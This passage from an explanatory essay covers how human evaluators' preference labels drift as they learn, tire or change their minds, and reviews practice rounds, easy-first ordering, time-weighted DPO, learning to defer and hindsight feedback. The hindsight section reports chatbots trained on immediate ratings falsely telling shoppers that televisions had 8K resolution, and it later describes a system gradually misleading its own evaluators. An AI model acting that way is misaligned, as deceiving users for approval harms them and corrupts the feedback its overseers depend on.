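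Practice comparisons need to be reviewed because people can repeat the same mistake throughout their practice. The Hopper contractor could have done 100 practice comparisons and still believed that the highest jump wins. Anyone who checked her first 30 would have noticed that when she was wrong, she tended to choose the higher jump.

Thorough training takes a lot of time and extra labelling. For *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), five students trained for two months, labelling six practice batches of 20 to 30 sentences and settling their disagreements in group meetings. Each then annotated about 800 sentences, so practice added 15% to 23% to the labelling. That is practical for a long project. But if each worker needs 80 comparisons to learn to catch an error and leaves after 100, as in the earlier example, a practice round long enough to teach this would use four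 fifths of each worker's labels, unless a reviewer's corrections made the learning faster.

Some projects instead teach people while they work. *DEXA* (2020) describes a method that shows crowd workers expert-labelled examples as they mark up reports of clinical trials, and mixes other expert-labelled items into the job to test the workers. The workers' labels agreed closely with the experts', but experts must label enough samples beforehand for the method to work.

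A project also needs trainers who can recognise the mistakes. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends choosing trainers for their teaching skill and annotation experience rather than their knowledge of the subject. This is sensible for outlining objects in a picture, but it would be a bad idea for judging medical answers, because a trainer who can't spot the error in a polished answer will teach people to prefer it.

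Practice rounds work only if people finish learning before their labels count. The simulations by Giles and Chan support a practice period but don't show how long it should be. All the annotators Markiewicz and colleagues studied had attended training, but their labels still changed over the following month. Practice on one model's answers also may not prepare people for the next model's mistakes.

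It is hard to tell how many projects train people with feedback. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) looked for such training in 74 machine-learning papers, and 63 gave no information about it.

### Easy items first

In *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2021) keep every label but put easy items first, so that people learn the task on them. They tested this with 40 volunteers, who each read 60 tweets about COVID-19 and chose which of six misconceptions each tweet expressed. Medical experts had already supplied the correct answers. The researchers made items harder by choosing wrong options that were more similar to the right one.

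Everyone saw the same ten tweets first, which confirmed that the groups started out about equal. The volunteers then saw the other 50 in one of four orders, with ten people in each group:

| Order of the tweets | Mean time per tweet | Median time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 seconds | 18.2 seconds | 84.7% |
| Easy to hard, using the true difficulty | 21.2 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 85.6% |
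| Easy to hard, as estimated by a language model | 23.2 seconds | 18.6 seconds | 83.6% |
| Easy to hard, as predicted from the person's own speed | 26.4 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 83.6% |

Working in order of true difficulty cut the mean time by 22%, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.723). Much of the reduction came from avoiding a few very long pauses, since the medians are nearly the same. Ten of the 500 answers in the random group reached the researchers' cap of 156 seconds, and none did in the true-difficulty group. Without those ten, the difference in mean time would shrink from 6.1 seconds to about 3.5.

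The study had ten people in each group, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Lee and colleagues also suggest that volunteers care about quality and will take extra time to get an answer right, so a bad order may slow them down without making them less accurate. Paid workers in a hurry might respond differently.

Outside an experiment, nobody knows beforehand how difficult each item is. The order based on people's own speed had almost no relation to true difficulty (correlation 0.005), because the model had too little data. Speed can also mislead in preference comparisons, where a novice who sees a polished wrong answer next to a plain correct one may choose quickly and confidently. A method that treats fast answers as a sign of easy items would schedule such pairs early, when she is most likely to get them wrong.

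Lee and colleagues warn that people may get bored if they label easy items first, and that a project which labels only part of its data would end up with mostly easy items. An easy-first order also makes learning harder to measure, because a fall in accuracy towards the end could be due to tiredness or to harder items. A random order spreads the hard items evenly.

### Giving old labels less weight

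Once the labels exist, a developer can still change how much each one counts. Son and colleagues do this with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Their version, NS-DPO (the NS stands for "non-stationary"), starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the time t:

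P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_t − b_t)))

The goal is to learn the scores as they are now, at time T. Most labels are older than that, so the method multiplies each label's penalty in training by a weight:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a label from the latest time step has a weight of 1, a label from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and a label from 50 steps earlier counts 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO. The method needs only a date for every label, so it requires much less knowledge than modeling how each person learns.

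Take the earlier example, with 80 novice labels that favour the correct answer, A, 30% of the time and 20 trained labels that favour it 90% of the time. If each novice label counts as a quarter of a label, the pooled rate for A is

(¼ × 80 × 30% + 20 × 90%) / (¼ × 80 + 20) = 60%

Without the weights it was 42%. A now leads by 0.41 instead of trailing by 0.32, but the estimate is less precise. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision:

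(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 40² / 25 = 64

The 100 labels are therefore worth about 64 equally weighted ones. Dropping the novices would give a rate of 90% but leave only 20 labels. Dropping them would be better for this pair, but a developer usually has one set of weights for the whole dataset, and the same novices may have judged many other pairs correctly.

NS-DPO weights labels by their date, not by the evaluator's experience. This is suitable when a whole society's opinions shift, but less suitable when workers come and go. If novices supply 80% of the labels in every month, discounting the older months leaves the pooled rate at 42% and only makes it less precise. The developer would have to measure each label's age by the number of comparisons the same worker has made since. Suppose every worker learns after 80 comparisons and leaves after 100, and γ is 0.95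 per comparison. The pooled rate would then be 69%, with an effective sample of about 39 for every 100 labels. This method requires annotator IDs as well as dates.

Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, here the gap in expected reward between the trained system and the best one for current preferences. The limit grows with the square root of the total change in preferences and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. When preferences are fixed, halving the limit for standard methods takes four times as many.

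The preferences can change suddenly or gradually, but the proof assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on the total change, and the best γ depends on that limit. A developer with new evaluators would have to guess how much they will learn. The proof also covers only a simplified kind of model and requires enough labels in every period and enough variety in the starting system's answers.

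### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model, using simulated drift. In one experiment, one reward model labeled the data for the first part of 100 time steps and another labeled the rest. The researchers measured accuracy by how often the trained system's preferences matched the second reward model's. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that ignored time. In another experiment, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, while the methods that ignored time scored about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

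When preferences didn't drift, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO, so using it unnecessarily may do little harm. But the best γ can be hard to find. In tests where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers calculated γ from the true date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know.

All these experiments define the newest preferences as correct. NS-DPO would have scored just as well if the second reward model had been the worse judge. The results are good evidence that weighting helps a system follow recent opinion, but determining whether recent opinion is better requires other evidence.

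Later methods apply the idea more selectively. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) builds a similar decay into training for multi-turn conversations, where a user's wishes may change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) object in *PEARL* that old feedback is seldom out of date in every respect. When the Hopper contractor reread her instructions, she changed her mind about height, but her early labels were still right wherever the higher robot had also gone further. Discounting all feedback by age gives those correct labels less weight too.

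One system learns each user's tastes and chooses among answers from several language models. It tracks how much evidence it has about different features of users and answers. When a user's rating differs from the prediction more than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about only the features involved. It then tries less familiar answers until its predictions improve.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on the PRISM ratings, with simulated changes in some users' preferences. With moderate drift, their system scored 4.0 points higher than one that always chose the predicted favourite, and between 3 and 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A system that never updated scored 0.480, compared with 0.537 for choosing at random.

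The method's running measure of each user's prediction error gives 70% of the weight to the latest rating. This lets the method react quickly, but a careless click can look like a change of mind.

### Asking people when they are likely to be right

In another method, learning to defer, a trained system either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. It should pass the case on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. For example, if the system is 85% likely to be right, it should defer to an expert who is 90% likely to be right, but not to one who is 75% likely to be right.

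Standard versions assume that an expert's accuracy depends on the case and not on when they see it. Mou and colleagues drop this assumption. Their main method uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. For each new case, the network receives the case itself and whether the expert was right on the last one it passed on. They compared it with a time-blind version of the same system:

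| Task | How the expert's accuracy changes | Time-blind system | Mou and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | Like real annotator 454, with a sharp late fall | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Image labels | Like real annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Image labels | Like real annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech | Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Hate speech | Improves, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |

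The experts in the table are simulated. For the image task, the researchers copied the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers, and for hate speech they used formulas. They also replayed 200 actual answers from each of the three workers and got gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance. The expert who improves with practice is the most similar to a learning evaluator, and the gain for that expert was 0.9 points.

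Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session the expert tends to do well. When the researchers withheld all feedback about whether the expert had been right, the gains on the image task were still 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points. But the simulated experts followed the same curve in testing as in training. A real newcomer might understand the task after 50 cases or after 300, and the system would need feedback to detect this. In tests with an unexpected drop in accuracy, feedback added as much as 0.58 points.

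That feedback requires verified answers. Training the system requires a record of whether the expert was right on every case, and during use, someone has to check at least some of the cases the system passes to the expert. A laboratory can do this for pictures of cats and trucks, but it is much harder for a long medical answer or a research plan, where checking may take more work than the original judgement. Developers rely on human feedback most for outputs like these because they have no other way to score them.

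Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely passes cases to an expert can't detect when the expert's accuracy recovers, and they suggest passing some on to check. A novice who gets few cases also gets little practice, much as the person in the lunch example never found out that she liked the curry. If the developer paid for the extra cases as training, the system could lose some accuracy at first but gain a better evaluator.

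### Rating an answer after its consequences

Some answers are easier to judge after someone has acted on them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators the likely consequences of an answer before they rate it. An evaluator who rates a chatbot's shopping advice right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make her prediction too optimistic. If she rates the advice after learning whether the product met her needs, the chatbot gains much less by exaggerating.

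Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the method simulates them. One language model plays the user and decides what to do after the conversation, and a world model predicts the outcome. The evaluator sees the decision and the outcome before giving feedback. The chatbot's claims can affect which decision the simulated user makes, but not the outcome predicted for that decision.

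Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. For each task, they collected 11,000 comparisons from a larger language model instead of from people. When the feedback came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the options had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback answered truthfully.

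The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning ten people to each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated its service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

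| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and not buying scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The differences in the last three rows are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). The chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, although one chatbot led people into much worse decisions, so a developer could not have identified the better one by collecting more immediate feedback.

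Participants saw the product's true features, so the study doesn't show how well people judge when the simulated outcome is wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model still gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, but it could distort training in other ways. For example, if the world model overestimated how well cheap televisions would suit buyers, the chatbot would be rewarded for recommending them.

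The method works best when consequences are quick and easy to describe. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not be enough for a long process with many stages. For example, a person deciding whether to leave her job might be happy with her decision after a month but regret it after a year. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience at first, so asking them for feedback at that point would have made the problem worse.

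Hindsight also can't correct every beginner's mistake. It would help an evaluator who can't yet tell that a confident answer is wrong, but the Hopper contractor had already seen what the robot did. She had trouble with the instructions, and she would have applied the same wrong criterion to any consequences the developer showed her.

### When later judgements are worse

Time weighting and hindsight feedback both favour later judgements, which is a mistake if the evaluator has become tired. Suppose she picks the correct answer 90% of the time in her first 80 comparisons and 60% of the time in her last 20. The pooled rate is 84%. Giving the early labels a quarter of the weight of the later ones, as in the novice example, lowers it to 75%. Fatigue can matter in practice. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly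 cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

The system may also have misled the evaluator. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a shopper who didn't know whether a television had 8K resolution might wrongly believe that it did after talking to the AI. An evaluator who learns most of what she knows about tax from the answers she is rating could be misled in the same way, but more slowly. If the system repeats an error often enough, she may start to mark correct answers down, and time weighting would give these labels the most influence. Her confidence wouldn't reveal the problem, since people who questioned a single AI adviser in the debate experiments became more confident without becoming more accurate.

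Such changes can be hard to tell from real reflection. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

People departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Over the sessions, some people's choices came to depend on fewer of the patients' features. They may have worked out what mattered to them or found a shortcut to finish the survey faster. Other people's choices varied without a clear direction. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier judgement, the later one,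 an average or neither, and conclude that the answer depends on why the person changed.

Stability isn't a safe guide either, since people in the same study who took more features into account were less consistent.

Where correct answers exist, a developer can mix comparisons with known answers into the evaluator's work and weight each period's feedback by measured accuracy instead of by date. About ten such comparisons per period are enough to distinguish 30% accuracy from 90%. Reliably distinguishing 85% from 90% takes nearly 700 per period, so this approach can catch beginners' serious mistakes but not their small ones.

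The kidney decisions have no answer key, so a developer could show a person two of her own conflicting choices and ask which one she stands by and why. Her reply would be another judgement, made later, so the developer should ask when she is rested and hasn't just read the system's arguments.
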